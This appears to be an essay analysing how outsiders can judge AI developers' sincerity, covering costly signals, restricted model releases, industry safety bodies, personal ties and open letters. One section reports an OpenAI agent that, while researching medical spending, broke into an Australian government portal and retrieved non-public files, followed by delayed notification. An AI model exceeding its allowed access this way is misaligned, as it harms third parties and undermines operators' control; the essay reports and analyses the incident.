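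A developer that wants to reassure the public is in a similar position to the peaceful government. If it holds back a model, it may lose customers to rivals even if it is sincere. In the last row of the first table, trust is worth 10, but the signal would cost an insincere developer 20 and a sincere one 11, so neither sends it. Sincere developers are then left with weaker signals, which insincere ones can more easily copy. This also weakens the case for suspecting a company that declines a demanding pledge, because it may be sincere but unable to bear the cost.

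Yoder doubts that audience costs can solve the problem. Voters tend to punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but hawkish voters may not mind one who breaks a promise to be conciliatory. He cites experiments in which participants punished leaders less for breaking an assurance than for backing down from a threat, or not at all. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment that points the other way, so the question is open even for states. For an AI company, the penalty depends largely on the audience. Customers who want a better model and investors who want a return may be pleased when the company drops a promise to hold one back.

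Spence's example also assumed that trust is worth the same to everyone. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state may gain more from seeming peaceful than a peaceful one does. They consider the extreme case, in which powerful AI would let the United States dominate its rivals permanently. Reassuring those rivals would bring peace whether the United States was restrained or aggressive, but an aggressive United States would also gain domination once it had the technology. While it waited, it would therefore willingly accept any sunk or installment cost that a restrained government would.

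An insincere developer may have a similar advantage. If regulators leave a company alone because they trust it, a sincere developer avoids some paperwork, while an insincere one can continue a dangerous project. Suppose that trust is worth 10 to the sincere developer and 20 to the insincere one. A signal that costs the insincere developer 12 no longer deters it, even though the same signal costs the sincere developer only 4.

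Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising in this situation because they penalise breaking the promise, but the penalty has to exceed what the developer would gain. The threat of losing a $1 billion deposit would deter a company that stood to gain $500 million, but not one that stood to gain $100 billion. Patell and Guest add that if AI makes a country vastly richer, sums that seem enormous today may seem trivial.

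They are less pessimistic about realistic cases than about the extreme one. Other countries may doubt that AI will ever allow such domination, or that the United States would want it. The United States would then only have to reduce suspicion enough that a preventive attack no longer seems worthwhile, and several imperfect measures together might achieve that. Partial reassurance can also help a regulator decide how often to inspect a company.

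### Taking the option away

Patell and Guest's alternative to costly signals is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes the feared behavior difficult or impossible later. A costly signal is meant to show that the sender doesn't want to break its promise, or to give the sender a reason not to. With a complete foreclosure guarantee, the sender can't break its promise even if it wants to. Outside audits have some of the same appeal because they also examine a company's actions rather than its motives.

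A developer that had promised never to release a certain model could delete every copy of it. Others would then no longer have to worry that the promise was insincere or that a new chief executive might break it. But they would have to know that no copy survived, which is hard to verify from outside. The problem is worse for states. According to Patell and Guest, a state's rivals would have to be confident that the AI systems they know about can't threaten them, and that there are no systems they don't know about. Checking for unknown systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country.

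Patell and Guest devote much of their discussion to guarantees built into AI systems. A country could try to build systems that lack dangerous capabilities, or that refuse to use them even when the operator asks. But dangerous capabilities may emerge as a by-product of general ability, and developers can't yet make their models refuse reliably. A model that refused to attack anyone might still help invent a weapon or build a successor that didn't refuse. Special hardware might limit what AI systems can do, but it could take several years to develop. Patell and Guest also warn that a method for permanently fixing a system's behaviour would make mistakes hard to correct, and could equally well lock in bad principles.

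Honest developers also lose something through foreclosure, since a company that deletes a model gives up its harmless uses along with the dangerous ones. Choosing to delete it is therefore also a costly signal of the company's priorities. If a regulator orders the deletion, the public gets the same protection against that model but learns nothing about the company.

### How "Decoding Intentions" read OpenAI and Anthropic

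The CSET paper makes an early attempt to apply signalling theory to particular AI companies. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender incurs a political, reputational or monetary cost if it fails to follow through. Taken literally, this definition fits tying hands and reducible costs better than the other two mechanisms, in which the sender incurs a cost even if it keeps its word, but the paper uses all four.

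One case in *Decoding Intentions* is the *GPT-4 System Card*, the report on risks that OpenAI published with its GPT-4 model in March 2023. The card describes flaws in the company's own product, such as a tendency to produce convincing falsehoods and an improved ability to give illicit advice, and outlines the safety work that OpenAI did before release. *Decoding Intentions* found that researchers interested in GPT-4's risks had received the card well, but that it had been less successful as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety.

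The paper attributes this mainly to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released four months earlier and meant to be a fairly inconspicuous research preview. OpenAI's other customers already used the underlying model widely, which is presumably why the company saw no need for such detailed safety testing. But the launch was a sensation and appeared to set off a rush among competitors. Outsiders drew conclusions from something OpenAI hadn't intended as a signal. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* lists this as a general lesson, and also warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

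The system card was a moderately good signal by Spence's test. Admitting to flaws might embarrass any developer, but one that had done no serious testing would have found such a document harder to write, because it would have had to do the testing first or invent the results. The card is weaker evidence of whether OpenAI would give up a product for safety, because it accompanied the release of one.

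*Decoding Intentions* was more favourable to Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. The paper said Anthropic did this deliberately to avoid adding to the hype around AI. It argued that the company had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to provoke.

Giving up the chance to be first is a substantial sacrifice that an insincere developer would be reluctant to make. If that is what happened, the delay is better evidence of restraint than the system card. But a company may also launch late because its product isn't ready or it lacks the staff to support it. Outsiders can't watch a company hold back something they have never heard of, so they have to rely largely on its own explanation, which is easy to give.

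Toner made this comparison while she sat on OpenAI's board. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, complained that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote in an email that the New York Times saw and Futurism quoted. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

The board dismissed Altman that November, and he returned within days. Marcus, in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, quotes Toner's later comment that the press had greatly overplayed the paper. She said the real problem was that Altman then lied to other board members to push her out. Fortune (2024) reported her claim that the four directors who dismissed him had stopped believing what he told them after years of such behaviour. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

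Signalling theory explains why Altman had a point about the weight of a director's criticism. A director risks little by praising her own company, so her praise would have revealed little about it. Criticising it can lose her the goodwill of its chief executive, and perhaps her seat, so readers have more reason to think she believes what she writes. But in the remarks that reporters quoted, Altman discussed the damage the paper might do, not whether its comparison was fair.

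### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic again withheld a model from public release. It gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing the harm attackers could do with the model's ability to find flaws in software.

The restriction looks like a costly signal because Anthropic gave up sales. The cost was closer to an installment cost than a sunk one, since it grew for as long as the restriction lasted and Anthropic could end it by lifting the restriction. Anthropic also tied its hands to some extent by telling the world that the model was dangerous, because it would have looked foolish if it had released the model to everyone a month later with no new safeguards.

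Publicity is another possible explanation besides restraint, and it affects the value of trust in Spence's condition. A model that is supposedly too dangerous to release attracts attention from customers, investors and governments, and an insincere developer would enjoy that attention as much as a sincere one. This benefit is somewhat limited because the organisations with access can see what the model does, and the attention would soon have become embarrassing if the model had turned out to be ordinary.

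Restricting a release costs a developer less when it lacks the computing capacity to serve the public. Suppose, using invented figures, that an insincere developer would earn 20 from a public release and 8 from a restricted one, so restriction costs it 12. If it has too few servers to meet public demand, it might earn only 10 from the public release, and restriction would cost it 2. If a reputation for safety is worth 10 to the developer, it would restrict the release in the second case but not the first.

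A shortage of servers doesn't fully explain why the company chose customers according to what they would do with the model. If capacity were the only problem, the company could have raised its prices or capped each customer's usage. Choosing them this way fits the stated concern about attackers better.

An act reveals an intention only if whoever performed it could have chosen otherwise, and government pressure can remove that choice. If officials had insisted on a restricted release, sincere and insincere developers would both have complied, and an outsider couldn't have told them apart. Yoder makes a similar argument about rising powers. China cooperated with American-led institutions in the early 2000s, but even if it had hoped to overturn them, it would have had good reason to cooperate to avoid provoking opposition while it was still relatively weak.

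Pressure is often a matter of degree, since an official who expresses concern makes a public release riskier without forbidding it. Pressure that began after April can't explain the original decision, though it might explain why the restriction lasted.

The table shows how much these possibilities matter to an outsider who initially gives Anthropic a 40% chance of being sincere. The percentages are again invented.

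| Situation in April | Sincere developers that would restrict access | Insincere developers that would restrict access | Belief after the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample servers, no pressure | 90% | 20% | 75% |
| Too few servers, no pressure | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Government insists | 100% | 100% | 40% |

An outsider who thought Anthropic was equally likely to be in any of the three situations would end up at about 51%. On these figures, the restriction is modest evidence of sincerity. It would be much stronger evidence if the outsider could rule out the other explanations.

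The explanations are compatible, since a company can be worried about attackers, short of servers and pleased with the headlines at the same time. Convenient restraint can still be sincere. Yoder regards this kind of ambiguity as a general obstacle to reassurance, because observers often can't tell which of a sender's concerns led it to cooperate.

Anthropic's internal records could settle some of this by showing how many customers it could have served in April, what officials had asked for and when, and whether anyone inside the company had argued for a wider release. The decision to hold back Mythos Preview would be far more revealing if it turned out that Anthropic had servers to spare, no official had objected, and a rival was about to launch a similar model.

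## Membership of industry and safety bodies

When Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of advanced AI, Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said in the Forum's announcement that the company had long been committed to a safer and more open AI ecosystem. People who find such a membership reassuring rely on one of two claims. One is that careful developers join these bodies, so membership helps identify them. The other is that joining makes developers more careful, because they learn from each other or don't want to embarrass themselves in front of their peers.

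The first claim is about selection and the second is about influence, and people easily confuse them. Members of a running club are usually fitter than their neighbours, but many of them could run well before they joined. Selection matters most to someone trying to read a developer's intentions, since the company's character is part of why it joined. A government deciding whether to encourage membership cares about influence, meaning whether joining changes how a company behaves.

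### An open club and a strict one

Suppose 50 out of 100 developers are careful, and any developer can join an organization by filling in a form and paying a fee. If 45 careful developers and 40 careless ones join, about 53% of the 85 members are careful. Learning that a developer is a member gives an outsider almost no reason to think better of it, because the chance that it was careful was already 50%.

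A stricter body audits its members and expels those that fail. Most careless developers never apply or don't remain members, so the body has 40 careful members and 5 careless ones, which makes 89% of them careful.

| Club | Careful members | Careless members | Share of members who are careful | Share of non-members who are careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 45 | 40 | 53% | 33% |
| Audits and expulsion | 40 | 5 | 89% | 18% |

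As with the popular pledge, staying out of the open club reveals more about a developer than joining it, though a third of the developers that stay out are careful. Staying out of the strict club looks even worse, but ten careful developers stay out of it, perhaps because they can't afford the audits.

The audits raise the likelihood ratio of membership from about 1.1 to 8 without making any developer more careful. Membership can therefore be good evidence that a developer is careful even if the club has no influence on its members. A club can also make some members more careful while membership remains weak evidence. If the open club's meetings taught 10 of its 40 careless members to be careful, that would be a real achievement, but 30 of its 85 members would still be careless.

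Evidence for selection has to come from before anyone joined. Evidence for influence is harder to find, because it has to show that members changed more than they would have done otherwise. Suppose that members averaged 10 serious incidents a year before joining and 6 afterwards, while the average for non-members fell from 14 to 10 over the same years. Members had four fewer incidents a year before joining, which is selection. Both groups then improved by four, perhaps because of a new law, so the members' improvement is not evidence of influence.

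Even if members had improved faster, they might have already decided to improve before they joined. The most convincing evidence would come from companies that joined for a reason unrelated to their plans, for example because a large customer suddenly required it.

### What the AI bodies ask of their members

The Partnership on AI appears fairly open to new members. Companies including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft formed it in September 2016. By 2020, according to VentureBeat, it had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups. Its *Transparency and Governance* explains that any company or organisation may apply at any time, and that the board, which has equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits, must approve each application. It doesn't give the board's criteria or specify whether the board can remove a partner.

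Companies that join the Partnership on AI make an annual charitable contribution. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI* reports that Wired estimated this at a few hundred thousand dollars. Partners seem to have very few other obligations, since the Partnership describes taking part in its research, meetings and guidelines as an "opportunity".

The Frontier Model Forum is more selective. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets out what a company has to do to get in:

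- show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale
- publicly acknowledge the risks of these models and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them
- show that it reviews the safety of its models, and that a review may delay or suspend a release
- show that it supports outside evaluations and research
- commit to joining in the Forum's activities and funding its safety work for at least three years

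A developer with no safety staff would struggle to meet these conditions, so they probably screen out some applicants. But a developer can have a review that "may" delay a release without ever having delayed one. Applicants also supply their own evidence, and the Frontier Model Forum's published criteria don't mention later audits or expulsion. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, representatives of its members make up the board that oversees it. A company that wanted to discipline another member would have to persuade representatives whose own companies might be disciplined later.

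The fees also do little to screen out insincere companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal year 2024 and $3 million for 2025. If all of the $3 million came from the six members' fees, each member paid $500,000 on average, a small sum for companies of their size.

A company's absence from the Forum is also hard to interpret, because the Forum admits only companies at or near the frontier. For membership purposes, a frontier model is one that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A small developer can't join, even with an excellent safety record. An outsider should therefore compare members only with companies that would qualify, and even then may not know which of them applied.

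The case that membership influences companies is somewhat better. In March 2025, the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. If one company discovers a trick that defeats its model's safeguards and warns the other five, all six can fix the problem. That would make the companies safer and benefit the public, but it wouldn't improve their intentions or help anyone learn what each company would do under pressure.

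### Two departures from the Partnership

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year. In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking. It had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and concluded that the Partnership's work could never match that position.

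Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied in an interview with VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She said companies were already making some incremental changes, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a deepfake detection challenge. She also pointed to work on fairness, accountability and transparency, but declined to name the companies involved.

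Access Now isn't an AI developer, so its resignation is evidence about the Partnership's influence rather than about any company's intentions. Its testimony deserves some weight because it had attended as a member and gave up a seat that it said had been useful. But its disappointment over facial recognition may have affected its view of everything else, and a year is a short time in which to judge. Lyons's reply does little to rebut the main complaint, because entering a deepfake challenge is a small change in how a company behaves, and outsiders can't check improvements at companies she wouldn't name.

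Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Partnership, had already made one real change in conduct that summer by temporarily stopping sales of facial recognition to American police. But they announced this during the largest protests in US history, and the Partnership had taken no position on whether anyone should use the technology. The protests seem a more likely cause than the membership.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, had left a few months earlier. It had joined in 2018 as the first and only Chinese member. According to *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, the company blamed the high membership fees and its own financial difficulties, while experts thought tension between the United States and China mattered more. Baidu's revenue in 2019 was $15.4 billion, so a fee of $300,000 would have been about 0.002% of it. The experts' explanation is more plausible, but neither explanation concerns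 how carefully Baidu built AI.

A departure reveals more when it follows a change that careful and careless members would view differently. Suppose the open club, with its 45 careful and 40 careless members, introduces audits, and 3 careful and 30 careless members leave. Only 9% of those leaving are careful, and the careful share of the remaining members rises from 53% to 81%. If the club had doubled its fee instead, and 5 of each kind had left, the departures would have revealed almost nothing. Leaving is stronger evidence than joining when joining was easy and staying has just become demanding. Neither the Partnership nor the Forum appears to have tested its members this way.

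### When chemical companies promised to do better

The best evidence on whether such clubs work comes from the chemical industry. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every large chemical company. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Jennifer Nash, who has compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, observes that such codes appear only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe. On Nash's account, the existence of a code partly reflects how worried people already are.

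Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. Its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to remove any member that persistently ignored the programme, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

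*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested both selection and influence. King and Lenox used the reports of toxic chemical releases that American law required from factories, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then calculated the expected releases for a facility based on its size and type of product. A company counted as dirty if its facilities released more than expected.

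Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, as were companies in dirtier branches of the industry and larger, better-known ones. The first claim about membership predicts the opposite. King and Lenox suggest that dirty companies had more to gain, because membership made them look like everyone else. After an accident, a member could argue that it had followed accepted practice. Patell and Guest's aggressive state similarly had more to gain from a good reputation than states that deserved one.

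They then measured how quickly each company reduced its pollution relative to its branch of the industry. A negative number in this table means members improved more slowly than non-members.

| Comparison, 1990–1996 | Difference in yearly improvement | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, allowing for size, initial pollution and similar factors | −0.045 | Yes |
| Companies, also allowing for fixed differences between them | −0.070 | No |
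| Facilities, allowing for the same factors as in the first row | −0.021 | Yes |
| Facilities, also allowing for fixed differences between them | −0.009 | No |

The differences are small compared with the typical variation in companies' scores, which is about 0.8 on the same scale. The second and fourth rows are a tougher test because they remove any permanent differences between companies. However, they provide less evidence about the programme, since only companies that joined or left during the period can show its effect. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to claim that Responsible Care slowed its members' progress, though they are more confident that it didn't speed it up.

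A comparison with the years before 1990 supports the same conclusion. After the programme began, non-members' yearly improvement in total toxic emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. The industry cut these emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully have claimed great progress since joining. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have improved non-members' performance more than members', by drawing campaigners' attention to companies outside it.

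Another possible explanation is that members reported their pollution more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The programme also covered matters that the data didn't capture, such as emergency planning. Companies that left looked much like those that stayed, so there was no sign that clean companies were quitting in protest, and departures would have revealed little about which companies were careful.

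King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the safety body that American nuclear operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful. It had few members, regulation limited how much they competed, and a government regulator backed it. The institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one of these cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that a voluntary programme may need penalties from informed outsiders.

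King later said in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. In response to the research, the chemical industry said it had replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, 2002). The poor results therefore apply to the early version of Responsible Care.

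### From 1,500 companies to six

Nobody could repeat this study on the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members are too few for that kind of statistical comparison, and hardly any similar companies exist outside it. AI also has no equivalent of ten years of public data on toxic releases. King and Lenox, who could study an industry with thousands of measurable facilities, warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

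The Forum may find it easier to influence its members because it has so few. Six companies can watch each other more closely than 160 can, and a disaster at one would probably hurt the other five. In this respect the Forum is more like the nuclear institute than the chemical association. But the nuclear operators competed less with each other and had a regulator that could shut them down. AI companies compete intensely, and a member that reported another to a regulator would help itself as well as the public, so members might be reluctant to share anything embarrassing.

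The finding that dirty companies chose to join in the chemical industry should be applied to the Forum with care, because the Forum requires its members to be capable of building or deploying the most advanced models. Its members may therefore pose more danger than a typical small developer even if they take more precautions. That difference would result from the entry rules and would not be evidence of bad intentions.

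Like Responsible Care, the Forum can improve its members' reputations without checking their conduct. Its entry conditions partly address this problem, since Responsible Care never asked companies to show a good record before joining. But without later checks, those conditions can only show what a company was like when it applied. Membership alone is therefore not a reason to expect a developer to be much better than others, though King and Lenox's findings don't show that members of AI safety bodies are worse.

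### OpenAI's late warning to Australia

OpenAI is a partner of the Partnership on AI, which recommends that developers report incidents in a timely way. Someone might infer that OpenAI would promptly warn the victim if one of its systems broke into somebody else's. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent, an AI system that can carry out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending when it hacked into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

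Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
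| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives a figure one day higher than the table's because it uses the California date of the breach, 18 June.

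These 83 days cover two failures. For the first 54, OpenAI may not have known about the breach, which it found during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. That suggests it was monitoring its agents poorly, but it couldn't have reported a breach it hadn't noticed. The remaining 29 days are more relevant to the Partnership's recommendation, because OpenAI knew about the breach by then. It may have known for longer than 29 days, since the documents show only that the security team had recorded the incident by 12 August.

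The EU's AI Act provides one standard for judging whether 29 days is timely. According to Fortune (2026), it gives providers of the most capable general-purpose models 15 days to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and two days for the most severe. Those deadlines didn't oblige OpenAI to notify Australia, but 29 days is nearly twice the longer one. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes OpenAI as saying in September, after Reuters reported on another incident, that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, its term for unintended behaviour by AI. If OpenAI was right, its years of membership in the Partnership and the Forum had not produced such a standard.

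A careful company might have needed some of those 29 days to work out what its agent had done. The email OpenAI eventually sent described the flaw in some detail and offered a briefing. But the portal remained vulnerable meanwhile, and a two-line warning would have let the agency take it offline. OpenAI also sent the email to a public tip-off inbox, although it had a team in Australia that could have telephoned. Not all of the delay was OpenAI's fault, because the agency then took five days to confirm the problem.

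Albanese said Altman had acknowledged that OpenAI's protocols "were not up to scratch". That explanation is compatible with good intentions, because staff may have wanted to warn Australia but had no procedure that told them whom to contact or by when. It is also compatible with the company preferring to keep quiet for as long as it could. We can't tell which is true from one late email, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would have been even slower if it had never joined the Partnership.

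The case shows that an outsider couldn't safely predict prompt reporting from membership alone. The Partnership could make such predictions more reliable by setting a reporting deadline in days and asking its partners to publish when they learned of each incident and when they told the victim. In this case, the documents that established the August date came out in late November, after an Australian senator asked for them.

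## Personal ties, signatures and resignations

Outsiders also judge a developer by the people who run it and work there. A founder may have pledged money to a cause, or a researcher may sign an open letter or resign in protest. Such acts can reveal a good deal about the person, but they don't necessarily reveal much about the employer.

The tie to effective altruism attracts the most attention. This movement urges people to do the most good they can with their money and careers, and its causes include global poverty, animal welfare and the risk of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI. *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* (2026), a hostile opinion piece in Spiked, described Anthropic's connections to the movement as so deep that it was tempting to call the company "an EA vehicle that just happens to also make AI models".

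### From a movement to a company

People who read a company this way are relying on a chain of four claims, and each can fail.

| Claim | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The movement wants to prevent an AI catastrophe, even at the expense of profit | Members have different priorities, and some joined to pay for malaria nets |
| The founder belongs to the movement, so she wants this too | She joined for friends, funding or reputation, or has changed her mind since |
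| She wants it, so she will choose caution under pressure | She thinks the safest course is to build powerful AI before someone careless does |
| She will choose caution, so her company will | Directors, investors or a government overrule her |

Suppose the four claims have a 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% chance of being true, each assuming the ones above it are true. These figures are invented and fairly generous, but the chance that all four are true is only about 30%. The company might be cautious anyway, for example because a regulator insists on it, but then the founder's membership would not be the reason.

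People with much the same fear of AI have campaigned to ban it, taken jobs in AI companies and founded their own. Outsiders who know that a founder has this fear can infer that she probably takes the subject seriously, but they learn much less about what she will do.

### How people read Bankman-Fried's pledge

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the effective altruism movement's most famous donor in 2022. Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* introduced him as a leading practitioner of effective altruism. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement, interviewed him a few months before FTX collapsed and told listeners that in 2016 he had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate at least 10% of one's income. Bankman-Fried also slept on a beanbag at his office, lived with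 roommates and planned to give away almost all of his money.

Wiblin asked Bankman-Fried what he could say to people who doubted he would follow through. Bankman-Fried replied that he had already given away $50 million to $100 million. He accepted that some people would dismiss this as PR, and suggested checking again in a year. Even the higher figure was at most 1% of his fortune, which was in the tens of billions. Wiblin said he had no doubts himself, partly because he couldn't see what would tempt a man who didn't care about yachts or fast cars.

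FTX went bankrupt that November. Bankman-Fried had used customers' deposits to prop up his trading firm, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

The beanbag was reasonable evidence that Bankman-Fried wouldn't spend his fortune on himself, but not evidence of how he would treat other people's money. In the interview, Wiblin remarked that betting $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for someone who wanted the money for himself, but "not so crazy" for someone who wanted to give it away. Bankman-Fried completely agreed. A listener who fully believed in his altruism therefore had reason to expect him to take enormous risks, which people don't usually want from someone who holds their savings.

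Four days after the bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried exchanged messages with the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper. She said he had been good at talking about ethics for someone who saw it as a game. He answered that he had to be, because "it's what reputations are made of, to some extent", and spoke of a "dumb game we woke westerners play". Many readers took this as a confession that his altruism was a front.

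He soon qualified it. The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried says 'f\*ck regulators' in wide-ranging interview with Vox* (2022) reported his claim that the messages were not meant for publication. A journalist who posts as Teddy later asked whether he had been talking about corporate social responsibility, not effective altruism. He said yes, and added that half of corporate social responsibility "was always just branding". But the journalist had suggested that answer to him, and by then he had good reason to choose his words carefully. White argued in *Everything Sam Bankman-Fried is doing* that all his public statements in this period were meant only to keep him out of jail.

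The messages are more believable than the later clarification, because they embarrassed him and he seems to have thought they were private. But they are poor evidence of what he believed when he took the pledge six years earlier. He may have been sincere then and changed later, or been sincere all along and committed fraud anyway.

Bankman-Fried's case refutes the idea that a public pledge, a frugal life and the trust of old friends together rule out fraud. Some people concluded from it that effective altruists in general are untrustworthy, but to establish that, they would need to know how often members commit fraud and how often similar people outside the movement do. The movement's two best-known billionaire donors in 2022 were Bankman-Fried, who committed fraud, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who did not. Even if they were a random sample, which they are not, the 95%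 confidence interval for the rate of fraud would run from about 1% to 99%. Thousands of less wealthy people had taken the same pledge, but they are not much help as a comparison either, because they had no exchange full of deposits to misuse.

### Anthropic and the movement

Bankman-Fried is one of Anthropic's links to effective altruism, because FTX invested about $500 million in the company in 2022. Anthropic also has closer links to the movement. Spiked describes the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic, as early advocates of effective altruism. According to Fortune (2025), the company quietly hired Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, in January 2025 to help with its safety strategy. Karnofsky had co-founded Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's largest funders. The trustees who help choose Anthropic's board have also included people from effective altruist organisations.

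Anthropic's leaders have since played down these links. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she was not an expert on effective altruism, didn't identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that this was "not a theme of the organization". Some members of the movement found these answers misleading. Others thought Anthropic's leaders still held the same principles and were avoiding a label that FTX had ruined.

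A founder would have wanted to drop the label after 2022 whether or not she had kept her principles. The distancing is therefore weak evidence that anyone's values changed, and better evidence of how the company talks about an awkward subject. Daniela Amodei's answer gives little hint of whom she had married, and a reader who knows might reasonably trust the company's account of other awkward subjects a little less.

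There is a decent case that the ties predict concern about safety. They are older than Anthropic, so nobody formed them to sell Claude. In the early 2010s, worrying about AI catastrophes brought people little money and some ridicule, which makes an early interest more credible than a recent one. People who share a worry also tend to hire each other, and Karnofsky's job lets him influence what the company does about that worry.

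But Anthropic's ties don't distinguish it very well from its main rival, OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky sat on its board from that year until 2021. Two of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 also had links to effective altruism. They had the formal power to remove him, but he soon returned. Anyone who expected in 2022 that OpenAI would act as its effective altruist directors wished would have been badly wrong.

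I think the ties are fairly good evidence that Anthropic's founders sincerely worry about AI, but much weaker evidence that the company would give up a product because of that worry.

### Musk and the six-month pause

Signing an open letter is more specific than belonging to a movement, because the signer endorses a particular text. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The partial copy on Longterm Wiki includes the principle that powerful systems should be developed only once people are confident that their effects will be positive. Elon Musk was among the most famous signatories.

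The letter is dated 22 March. Musk had incorporated xAI, his own AI company, in Nevada on 9 March, although he didn't announce it until July. He was therefore asking other companies to pause while setting up a competitor to them.

Elon Musk signed the March 2023 open letter asking AI labs to pause training for six months, and he founded xAI the same year. He didn't do what he had asked others not to do, although it looks like hypocrisy. The letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and xAI's first model, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4 by the company's own test results. But the request required little sacrifice from him, because a pause would have held up OpenAI for six months while xAI, which had no model yet, hired staff and bought chips.

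Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years, so he may have been sincere. But he would also have signed if he only wanted time to catch up, so his signature is very weak evidence of either motive. A signature from an OpenAI executive would have been far more informative, since OpenAI would have had to stop.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Most of the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" worked for companies that a slowdown would affect. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the day it appeared, 28 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want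 a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The consequences of signing depended partly on whether signers gave their names. The first two columns of figures come from a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. The last column gives Andrew Trask's estimates, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. These percentages are rough because Trask used staff numbers from LinkedIn and a slightly later count of signatures.

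| Employer | Signatories | Anonymous signatories | Share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 (24%) | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 (18%) | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 67 (35%) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 (18%) | No estimate |

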